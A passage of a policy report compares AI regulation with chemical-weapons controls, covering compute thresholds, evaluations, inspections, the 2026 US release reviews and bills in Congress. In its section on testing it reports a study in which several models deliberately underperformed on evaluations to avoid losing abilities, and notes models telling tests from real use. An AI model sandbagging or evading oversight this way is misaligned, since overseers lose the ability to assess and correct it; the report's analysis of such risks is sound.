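| Size of developer | Yes | Usually, from accounts | Small companies with capable models |

### Who the laws cover

The EU's AI Act has two levels of obligations for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can do only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, does not count as general purpose even above that threshold.

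EU law places stricter duties on general purpose models with "systemic risk". The legal test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page (law as of July 2026). The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model that used less, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Keeping a model in-house may not exempt it from the law, according to Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. The rules on models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

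California's threshold is ten times as high. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill originally set that figure at $100 million, and its sponsors raised it to address opposition.

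As first signed, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defined large developers as those that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, JD Supra reports. It also covered some models made by distillation (using a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities). A 2026 amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also has no distillation test, and it exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

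*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) explains that New York does not count companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models as frontier developers. New York and California now cover almost the same companies, which simplifies compliance. But to match California, New York dropped the only test that addressed small models derived from large ones. Other states may still choose different rules. A Michigan bill would ignore compute and cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

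### Working out a model's compute

Engineers commonly estimate the compute needed to train a language model as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that make up the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six.

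Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The table compares this model with three other invented models trained on the same amount of text.

| Parameters | Training compute | EU systemic risk threshold (10^25) | California and New York threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
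| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| 2 trillion | 1.8 × 10^26 | Above | Above |
| 1 trillion, but only 40 billion used for each token | 3.6 × 10^24 | Below | Below |

The 70-billion-parameter model is still a general purpose model under EU law, but its provider has lighter duties, such as documentation. The model in the last row has a common design that uses only part of the model to process each token. The formula counts only that part, so this model needs a tenth of the compute of the 400-billion-parameter model even though it is larger.

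Developers often have to estimate compute before training ends, so the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. If a company reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, just above the threshold.

The total also depends on what developers have to count. Many models are trained partly on text that other models wrote. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. It does not have to count the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic text, or to train a larger model that it distilled into a smaller one. Other jurisdictions could set different counting rules, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a model might then be covered in one American state but not in another with the same threshold.

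They also expect some companies to keep their models just below the threshold. Nvidia has already done this with chips. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its leading chips to comply and kept selling them there. The Commerce Department extended the restrictions to the modified chips a year later.

### Why compute is a weakening proxy

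The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, supporters of California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 chose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. No research had found that models become especially dangerous at that level, but the choice made sense while developers improved their models mainly by making them bigger and training them on more text.

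In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons about a question before answering. It does better on many tasks when it reasons for longer. An operator can therefore make the same model more capable by using more compute on each answer, and a threshold for training compute doesn't count that extra compute.

OpenAI trained o1 to reason with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. Training after the initial phase used to take about 1% of a model's compute, but by mid-2025 observers put it at 10 to 20%. California and New York include reinforcement learning in their compute totals, but two models with the same total can still differ greatly in what they can do if one operation of reinforcement learning adds more ability than one of ordinary training.

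Small models have also become much better. OpenAI's o1-mini, a far smaller version of o1, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in those subjects within months. Neither small model's training is likely to have reached 10^26 FLOP. A company can run dozens or hundreds of small models in parallel on one task, but the threshold applies to each model's training separately.

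Compute remains a reasonable way to find the developers at the frontier, since they usually train the largest models and know roughly how much compute they will need. It is much worse at finding dangerous models behind the frontier, and a compute threshold covers a growing number of ordinary models. In July 2025 France and Germany were pushing for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, combined with a way for developers to contest their classification. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The Commission can change the threshold without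 new legislation, but it was still 10^25 in July 2026.

### Cost, data and tests

The amount of computing needed to reach a cost threshold rises automatically as computing gets cheaper. Suppose the threshold is $100 million, which buys 10^26 operations today, and the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every two years. In four years, training a model with 10^26 operations will cost $25 million, well below the threshold. This protects small companies from rules meant for the frontier, but it also releases developers from those rules once a dangerous ability becomes cheap. Training costs can fall quickly. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that the cost of training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

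A trigger based on training data comes closest to a chemical schedule, because it singles out a kind of model by what it is likely to do. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report most models only if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The lower threshold would have covered many specialised design tools without affecting ordinary chatbots, but the word "primarily" left a gap. A general model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, 2% of them on biological sequences, would have had 10^24 operations of biological training. That is ten times the lower threshold, but the developer would not have had to report the model under either threshold. The gap matters more now that a general model can compete with specialists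 at designing genetic sequences, as Claude Mythos 5.1 did in Anthropic's test.

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what legislators care about, much as a toxicity test does for a chemical, but Ball and Ramakrishnan object to using them as the trigger for regulation. Experts disagree about which abilities matter and how to measure them. Some dangerous properties may appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. And if a bad result brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one.

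This last problem is serious but avoidable. A law can use compute or company size to decide who must run tests, and then use the results to decide which models need stronger safeguards. Companies could then no longer escape the law by avoiding tests, because that would itself be a violation. SB 53 partly does this by requiring large frontier developers to define and assess their own capability thresholds. Small developers are exempt, so nobody has to test their models.

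### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose an entity-based rule, which would cover companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research, such as $1 billion a year. Legislators without technical training can track frontier companies more easily than they can track those companies' models. A high threshold also exempts start-ups and lets scarce regulatory staff concentrate on a few companies.

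A company-based law also avoids having to define a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models, so a law that requires a report on each new one must specify which changes make a model new. That definition could be so strict that it requires paperwork for trivial updates, or so loose that it misses an important change. A company-based law can instead require regular reports on everything the company is training or running, plus an extra report before any decision that could substantially increase the danger.

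A company can also create risks that none of its models poses alone. In one of their examples, a developer has a highly capable AI agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. The two might be dangerous together, even if the weaker model is far below any threshold.

They compare AI developers to banks, which the law often regulates as companies because a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug laws focus on individual products because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. The comparison with banks fits hosted models, since the developer can change them or their safeguards at any time. It fits open-weight models less well, because the developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

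One objection is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries. Three subsidiaries that shared a $1.2 billion research budget equally would each spend $400 million and stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. California and New York take a similar approach when they add affiliates' revenue to a company's own. A genuine spin-off is harder to deal with, because researchers who leave to found an independent company take much of their knowledge with them, but their old employer's spending does not count towards the new company's total.

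The harder objection is that small companies may have dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a company-based law may not be enough if such models spread, and admit they have no very good answer for AI systems behind the frontier. They suggest a separate regime if only a few companies make such systems, and investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure if many do. They think limits on who may possess powerful models are conceivable but would seriously threaten personal liberty.

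The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, covers almost any production of a Schedule 1 chemical, however small the company, because a small factory's nerve agent is as deadly as a large one's. Under an equivalent of the spending trigger, inspectors would visit only the biggest chemical companies. California's legislature recognised this gap in SB 53, where it wrote that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and require another law.

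SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act combine both approaches, since a company faces the fuller duties only if it has trained a large enough model and has enough revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described a similar mixture as a possible intermediate step. But revenue is a worse measure than spending. A start-up that spends $2 billion on research and has no revenue would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test, but would not be a large frontier developer under either law.

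### A stale threshold and a stale list

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes what happens when a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. The rule may be overinclusive, covering things it should leave alone, or underinclusive, missing things it should cover. Some error is acceptable because a proxy can be easier to follow and enforce than the goal itself, as with a speed limit compared to an order to drive safely. Rules on new technologies are especially vulnerable to misspecification because the technology may change while the wording stays the same.

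US export controls on supercomputers are a close precedent for compute thresholds. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon caught up, and the government raised the limit six times between 1994 and 2000, to 85 billion. By then buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster more powerful than most supercomputers. The government kept using the measure until 2006, which restricted American companies but no longer kept such computing power from anyone.

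Chemical lists become outdated in a different way from lists of AI models. An entry for sarin stays accurate because neither sarin nor the human body changes much. A chemical list fails mainly when someone uses a chemical that isn't on it, as Navalny's poisoners did. This can happen quickly when producers look for substitutes, as fentanyl producers do. But governments can add the missing chemical without weakening the existing entries.

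A compute threshold can be too broad and too narrow at the same time, and changing the number reduces one error but increases the other. Suppose an older model with modest abilities used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a newer, dangerous one used only 6 × 10^24. Any threshold low enough to cover the newer model would also cover the older one, which is harmless. The EU's threshold of 10^25 covers the harmless model and misses the dangerous one. Raising it to 10^26 would exempt the harmless model but still miss the dangerous one. Lowering it to 5 × 10^24 would cover both, along with every harmless model between the old threshold and the new one.

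The article recommends that legislators state in the law what a threshold is for, review the threshold often and let agencies update it quickly. These steps would help the EU and the American states keep their thresholds close to the frontier. But compute would still not be a good measure of danger, so regulators also need a way to cover individual models that the threshold misses.

### Could AI law copy the Convention?

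The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals by purpose as well as listing them in schedules, so a poison missing from the schedules is still banned if it is intended as a weapon. SB 53 has no similar ban. Its duties don't apply to models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, although it encourages frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their smaller models. The EU Act is somewhat closer to the Convention, because its compute threshold only creates a presumption and the underlying test is broader. Unlike the Convention's ban, though, that test depends on a model's capabilities rather than its intended use.

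A purpose-based ban for AI would make it a crime to develop, supply or use a model to cause mass harm, whatever the model's size. This would partly duplicate existing law, because a poison that someone designs with AI and makes for an attack is already a chemical weapon under the Convention. The ban would matter mainly for people who act earlier, such as someone who knowingly adapts a model for an attacker.

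A purpose-based ban on models would be harder to enforce than the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban, because the quantity someone holds is a clue to purpose for chemicals but not for models. The type of model can sometimes suggest its purpose. For example, a company with no laboratory and no customers would have to explain why it had trained a model on data about toxins. But with a general purpose model, investigators would need other evidence of intent, such as messages or purchases. A purpose-based ban could help prosecutors, but it would rarely help regulators find a dangerous model.

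The other half of the Convention's design carries over better to AI models. If a threshold decides only who has to report and accept checks, it can be fairly rough. Setting it too low creates unnecessary paperwork, and setting it too high means regulators learn about some models late. Deliberate misuse remains a crime either way. The same errors would do much more harm if the threshold decided who may train or release a model.

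AI law could therefore pair a ban on conduct with reporting thresholds based on compute and company spending. Regulators would also need the power to bring individual models under the rules quickly when tests show they are dangerous. The European Commission already has such a power. California's legislature removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust definitions. The state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, so each change needs a new law. A power to designate individual models is useful only if someone tests models below the thresholds, because their developers may not be required to.

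## Can AI models be inspected and licensed the way chemical plants are?

Once a law has identified which developers to check, an evaluator can examine their records and premises much as an OPCW inspector does at a chemical plant. But what the model can help people do matters most and is hardest to establish.

### What a test can prove

A second laboratory can confirm what a chemical sample contains, and a mass balance can show that a company has not diverted more of a chemical than the measurement error.

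An evaluator gives a model tasks and scores the results. One success proves that the model can do a task, but failures are weaker evidence that it can't, partly because of chance. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a computer network in 1% of attempts, and the evaluator runs the test 100 times. There is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that the evaluator sees no success, yet an attacker who runs the model 1,000 times will almost certainly get one. After *n* failures without a success, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 3/*n*, or 3% after 100 failures.

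Repetition helps an attacker less in biology, because someone who collects 1,000 laboratory protocols, of which one is correct, still has to find out which one works.

A model may also fail at a task because the evaluator wrote poor prompts, allowed too little time or didn't connect the right software. An evaluator can therefore report only that certain methods, with a certain budget, did not reveal a capability.

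More testing doesn't help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues gave models a document indicating that the developer would remove some of their abilities if they scored highly in arithmetic. Several models then deliberately scored lower. The setting was artificial, and the result doesn't show that models hide dangerous abilities in ordinary evaluations. But if a model did, even 10,000 test runs would reveal little about its behaviour outside tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test and ran the engine more cleanly.

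A plant manager can also tidy up before an inspection, so the OPCW gives short notice and picks some sites at random. AI evaluators can make tests look like ordinary work, or study records of how a model behaved in actual use. The records are more convincing, but they exist only after people have used the model, at least inside the company.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate — and a bipartisan solution* argues that the government can't simply pay its own agency to run the necessary tests because they don't exist yet. That is true of tests that could certify a model as safe, but useful tests of biological and cyber abilities do exist.

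### What an inspector can count

Chips, electricity use and running time are physical quantities, so an inspector can draw up a mass balance for computing much like the one for chemicals. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its records list 4.1 million for training, 2 million for serving customers, 0.7 million for experiments and 0.2 million for repairs and idle time, which leaves 0.2 million unexplained.

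If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the chips could have performed about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP in the missing time. That is enough to train a small general purpose model under the European Commission's guidelines, but only about 3% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The company could not have secretly trained a frontier model in that time, but it could have adapted an existing model for a dangerous purpose, which takes far less computing.

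Inspectors can also check a developer's security by reading the access logs, finding out who can copy the weights, and hiring specialists to try to break in. They can examine records to see whether the developer ran the tests it promised, what the results were, and who approved the release. An outsider can repeat these checks, which show whether a developer follows its own procedures but not whether those procedures are good enough.

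AI companies have trade secrets too, and an inspector who took away a copy of the weights would create a new opportunity for theft. One solution, modeled on the Convention's rules on managed access, is to run the tests on the developer's machines under supervision and let the inspectors leave with only the results.

### What current laws require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out detailed steps for meeting these duties. A company that doesn't sign the code has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

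| | European Union | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | The code asks for a written framework, and a report on each model for the Commission's AI Office | Large developers publish and follow a framework | Much the same as California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
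| Outside evaluators | Expected under the code, with exceptions | Not required, but developers must disclose how far they used any | Not required |
| Power over a release | The Commission can test a model itself and order its withdrawal | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

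The American laws require something like the Chemical Weapons Convention's declarations, but not its inspections. California's SB 53 makes large developers send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. But state inspectors don't visit, so the authorities depend largely on those employees to learn that a company has broken its own framework. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing the law to matter elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

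A duty to report incidents works only if the definition of an incident fits the technology. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* examines an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The platform is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" in the AI Act apparently means physical objects. Since no physical object was damaged, the developer would have had no duty to report. The Commission has recognised this mismatch in its guidelines and offers a workaround for cybersecurity.

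US state laws also count it as an incident when a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls. The June draft of the Great American AI Act left this out, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### The US release reviews of 2026

Until spring 2026, the Trump administration mostly tried to remove rules on AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces that policy through the AI Action Plan of July 2025, an executive order in December and recommendations to Congress in March. In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had unusual hacking abilities.

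On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

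Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Three days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Export controls normally keep goods and technology from foreign buyers, but Anthropic had to take both models offline until 1 July.

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 at the time. On 26 June it gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked it to limit access this way. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

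The Trump administration finished its voluntary AI testing framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

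### Reasons and criticisms

The administration's main concern was hacking. A short delay gives the owners of vulnerable computers time to fix them, and the government can't stop a company that disagrees if the programme is purely voluntary. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials applied that reasoning consistently, or what Anthropic changed before its models returned.

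The Center for American Progress, a centre-left think tank, accepts that the controls on Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but it objects to unchecked discretion. The Defense Department had been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since February, so the company could not be sure that the controls were only about safety. The think tank also warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model, or hold back a company's release to favour a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These abuses are hypothetical, but they would be hard to detect under the current arrangement.

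*Check Before Launch*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, calls the system ad hoc and proposes replacing it with mandatory vetting. In September a coalition with similar demands wrote to Senate leaders, asking for binding government safety standards and compulsory independent audits in a letter published by ARI (2026). The signatories, who include the consumer group Public Citizen and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies, think voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose.

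On the right, *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, by King of the Foundation for American Innovation, backs a bill that would license private verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. King argues that fixed standards would not keep pace with changes in capabilities and good practice. The critics disagree about how strict the rules should be, but they all want Congress to write them.

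### Three bills in Congress

Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most detailed proposals under consideration in December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

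| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representative Trahan (Democrat) | Representatives Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Senator Schiff (Democrat) |
| Who evaluates | Licensed private verifiers | Government staff inside the companies | Private verifiers |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Yes | Release depends on approval |
| Approval before every release | No | No, but models must meet the standards | Yes |

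Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill comes closest to a drug approval system. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the administration's current practice. That practice lacks public criteria and a right of appeal, which a statute could at least add.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes minimum standards that states may exceed, civil penalties, and a targeted emergency power. Government evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The draft's most unusual provision would let the Center for AI Standards and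 Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of AI research, so CAISI could forbid fully automated AI research. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency power would apply almost immediately.

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed public text. Trahan first wrote it with the Republican Jay Obernolte, and their July version would have overridden state laws on the same subjects. She has since dropped that clause, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill. The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would make the largest developers hire an independent verification organisation. The government would license these verifiers, examine their methods and funding, and revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned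 out to be inadequately protected. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

This threat gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but catastrophes are rare, so a lax verifier might go many years without a failure exposing it. Pressure from its customers is more immediate. A verifier with five clients of equal size loses a fifth of its income if one leaves.

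The July bill also sets a difficult standard, which requires a kind of judgement that an inspector weighing a drum of chemicals never has to make. A developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking probability and size into account. Suppose a verifier values the benefits at $50 billion and estimates a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If a second verifier puts the chance at 7%, the expected loss is $70 billion and the model fails. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, two ways of estimating the success of one kind of computer attack gave results that differed by about a factor of seven.

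Government testing is the alternative to private verifiers, but it needs staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a required test is effective only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with new releases. It adds that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, government evaluators might be faster and more independent than a private industry that does not yet exist. Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and considers it too small for systematic assessments. This budget is less than a fifth of what the OPCW is meant to receive each year. With so few developers to assess, the case for government evaluators is strong if Congress pays for them.

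The White House is meanwhile relying on an agreement with the companies. Its AI task force adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December, the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of the agreement, which is not binding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

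The companies have four weeks to choose auditors, while the FRONTIER Act would give the government 180 days to write the rules on who qualifies as one. Early audits could still be useful for checking security and records, where the methods are well established. But the companies will choose their auditors before the January date for the control standards, and a bad report would not automatically have legal consequences.

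### A precedent for licensing the work itself

Most of these proposals focus on a finished model. The US Federal Select Agent Program applies earlier, licensing laboratory work with about 60 dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. Congress first ordered controls on transfers of these agents in 1996, after a man in Ohio obtained plague bacteria by post under false pretences. It extended the rules to possession and use in 2002, after anthrax sent by post killed five people.

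A laboratory must register before it may hold a listed agent above any exempt amount. Registration lasts at most three years. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, and inspectors visit the laboratory. The laboratory must also keep an inventory and report any theft, loss or release. Certain experiments need separate approval, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. The programme has covered between 200 and 250 organisations in recent years, far more than there are frontier AI developers.

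A similar licence for AI could require a developer to pass security inspections, get approval for particular kinds of training and vet staff who can copy the weights. The SAFE AI Act's limits on automated research resemble the programme's rules on restricted experiments. However, a laboratory that applies to work with anthrax already knows what it does, while a developer that applies to train a larger model can only predict what the model will be able to do. The regulator would therefore have to judge the developer's precautions without knowing exactly which capabilities they needed to guard against.

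Licensing and inspection have not prevented serious failures. In 2015 the US Army learned that its Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been shipping live anthrax for more than a decade to laboratories that expected dead samples. Nearly 200 laboratories had received it. Vetting has limits too. The FBI concluded that an Army scientist with authorised access had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the 2002 law. The number of papers and authors grew, helped by a large increase in funding, but each paper cost roughly two to five times as much. The work did not become concentrated in a few institutions, although many had expected it to. This is mildly reassuring for people who,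 like Jeremy Howard, fear that licensing would entrench the leading AI companies. But public grants paid for most of that research, whereas a new AI company would have to cover its own compliance costs while competing with established firms.

### An international inspectorate

National licences do not bind developers abroad, so some researchers propose an international body. *Governing dual-use technologies*, by Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, draws lessons for AI from the OPCW, the International Atomic Energy Agency and three other arms control arrangements. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose an organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether it did so properly. Members could refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified countries or to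 buy products that rely on AI from those countries.

This division of work resembles the one between national authorities and the OPCW. It would also keep foreign inspectors away from most of a company's secrets.

A limit on very large training runs would be the easiest for an inspectorate to verify. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 of the chips from the earlier example. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the site needs about 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites and power companies. Smaller runs would be much easier to conceal. A treaty could therefore deal with a race between states to build the largest models, but it would do little about a small group that adapts an existing one. The Convention's 30-tonne threshold has the same weakness.

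The politics would be harder than for chemical weapons. States that joined the Convention gave up a weapon and kept their chemical industries. The United States and China would have to open the AI industry itself to inspection, and both expect AI to bring them economic and military advantages. It is also discouraging that no member has ever requested a challenge inspection and that the treaty took more than a decade to negotiate.

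A more modest body could start by agreeing on how to measure computing power, report incidents and test models. It could not detect cheating, but a later treaty would need the same definitions. The Australia Group's members likewise aligned their export lists long before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect.

### Protections against arbitrary decisions

The chemical regimes publish their reporting duties, inspection limits and lists of controlled chemicals. The EU also publishes the grounds for refusing a private buyer a licence for explosives precursors. A laboratory that loses its registration under the Select Agent Program can appeal in writing within 30 days.

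In the summer of 2026, American developers had no published standard that their models had to meet, and no public rule set a deadline for the government's decision, required written reasons or gave them an appeal. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts decisions made under it from the usual rules on public consultation and court review. Chemical exporters face the same exemption, but they at least have published lists and a standard procedure for licence applications.

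The July version of the FRONTIER Act would fill most of these gaps. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Congress would receive every order.

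The bill would still allow a shutdown of 19 days, the length of Anthropic's, but the company would know the reason for it and what would end it. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration might try to get around that by citing another reason, such as ordinary trade policy, so the courts would have to examine a restriction's real purpose.

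If an AI regulator published its test questions, a developer could train a model to pass the test. The OPCW publishes its thresholds and inspection rules but does not announce which Schedule 3 plant it will visit next. The regulator could likewise publish the abilities it tests for, the result that counts as a failure and the deadline for a decision, but keep the questions secret.

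## What changes when a model can be copied and modified?

A factory that uses up a drum of precursor has to order another, and each order gives a seller a new chance to ask questions. A model's weights are a file that can be copied while leaving the original intact, and the copy works just as well. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the file takes up 2.8 terabytes. It fits on a portable hard drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second can send it anywhere in about six hours.

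### Quantities, borders and recalls

Quantity thresholds serve no purpose for a model, because it is never used up. Mass balances can't reveal theft, because nothing is missing after a thief copies a file. The developer can detect the theft only from other signs, such as access logs or unusual network traffic.

The hardware that runs the model can still be counted. Just loading Kimi K3 at one byte per parameter takes at least 20 data-centre chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each. Few individuals own that much hardware, so most would have to rent it or pay a company that hosts the model. Rental and hosting companies could check their customers, although a harmful use needs no more chips than a harmless one.

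Export licences work for chemicals because a ship or lorry has to carry the goods across a border, whereas model weights are files that can be sent abroad without passing through customs. The law can still forbid a company to send its weights abroad. A US rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the largest closed models. It exempted published weights, since a licence can't restrict what foreigners can already download. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

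Recalls depend on knowing where a product went. EU law requires every food business to record whom it bought from and whom it sold to, so regulators can trace a contaminated ingredient in both directions. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) suggests similar records for AI, so that investigators could trace a harmful model back to the one it came from. A criminal who modified a model would not keep such records, though honest companies could.

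Even honest use of a model is hard to trace. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report notes that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Airbnb and DoorDash told the investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Sales records are therefore little help in tracing who uses which model.

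### Hosted, stolen and published weights

How much control survives depends on who has the weights.

| | Hosted by the developer | Stolen | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
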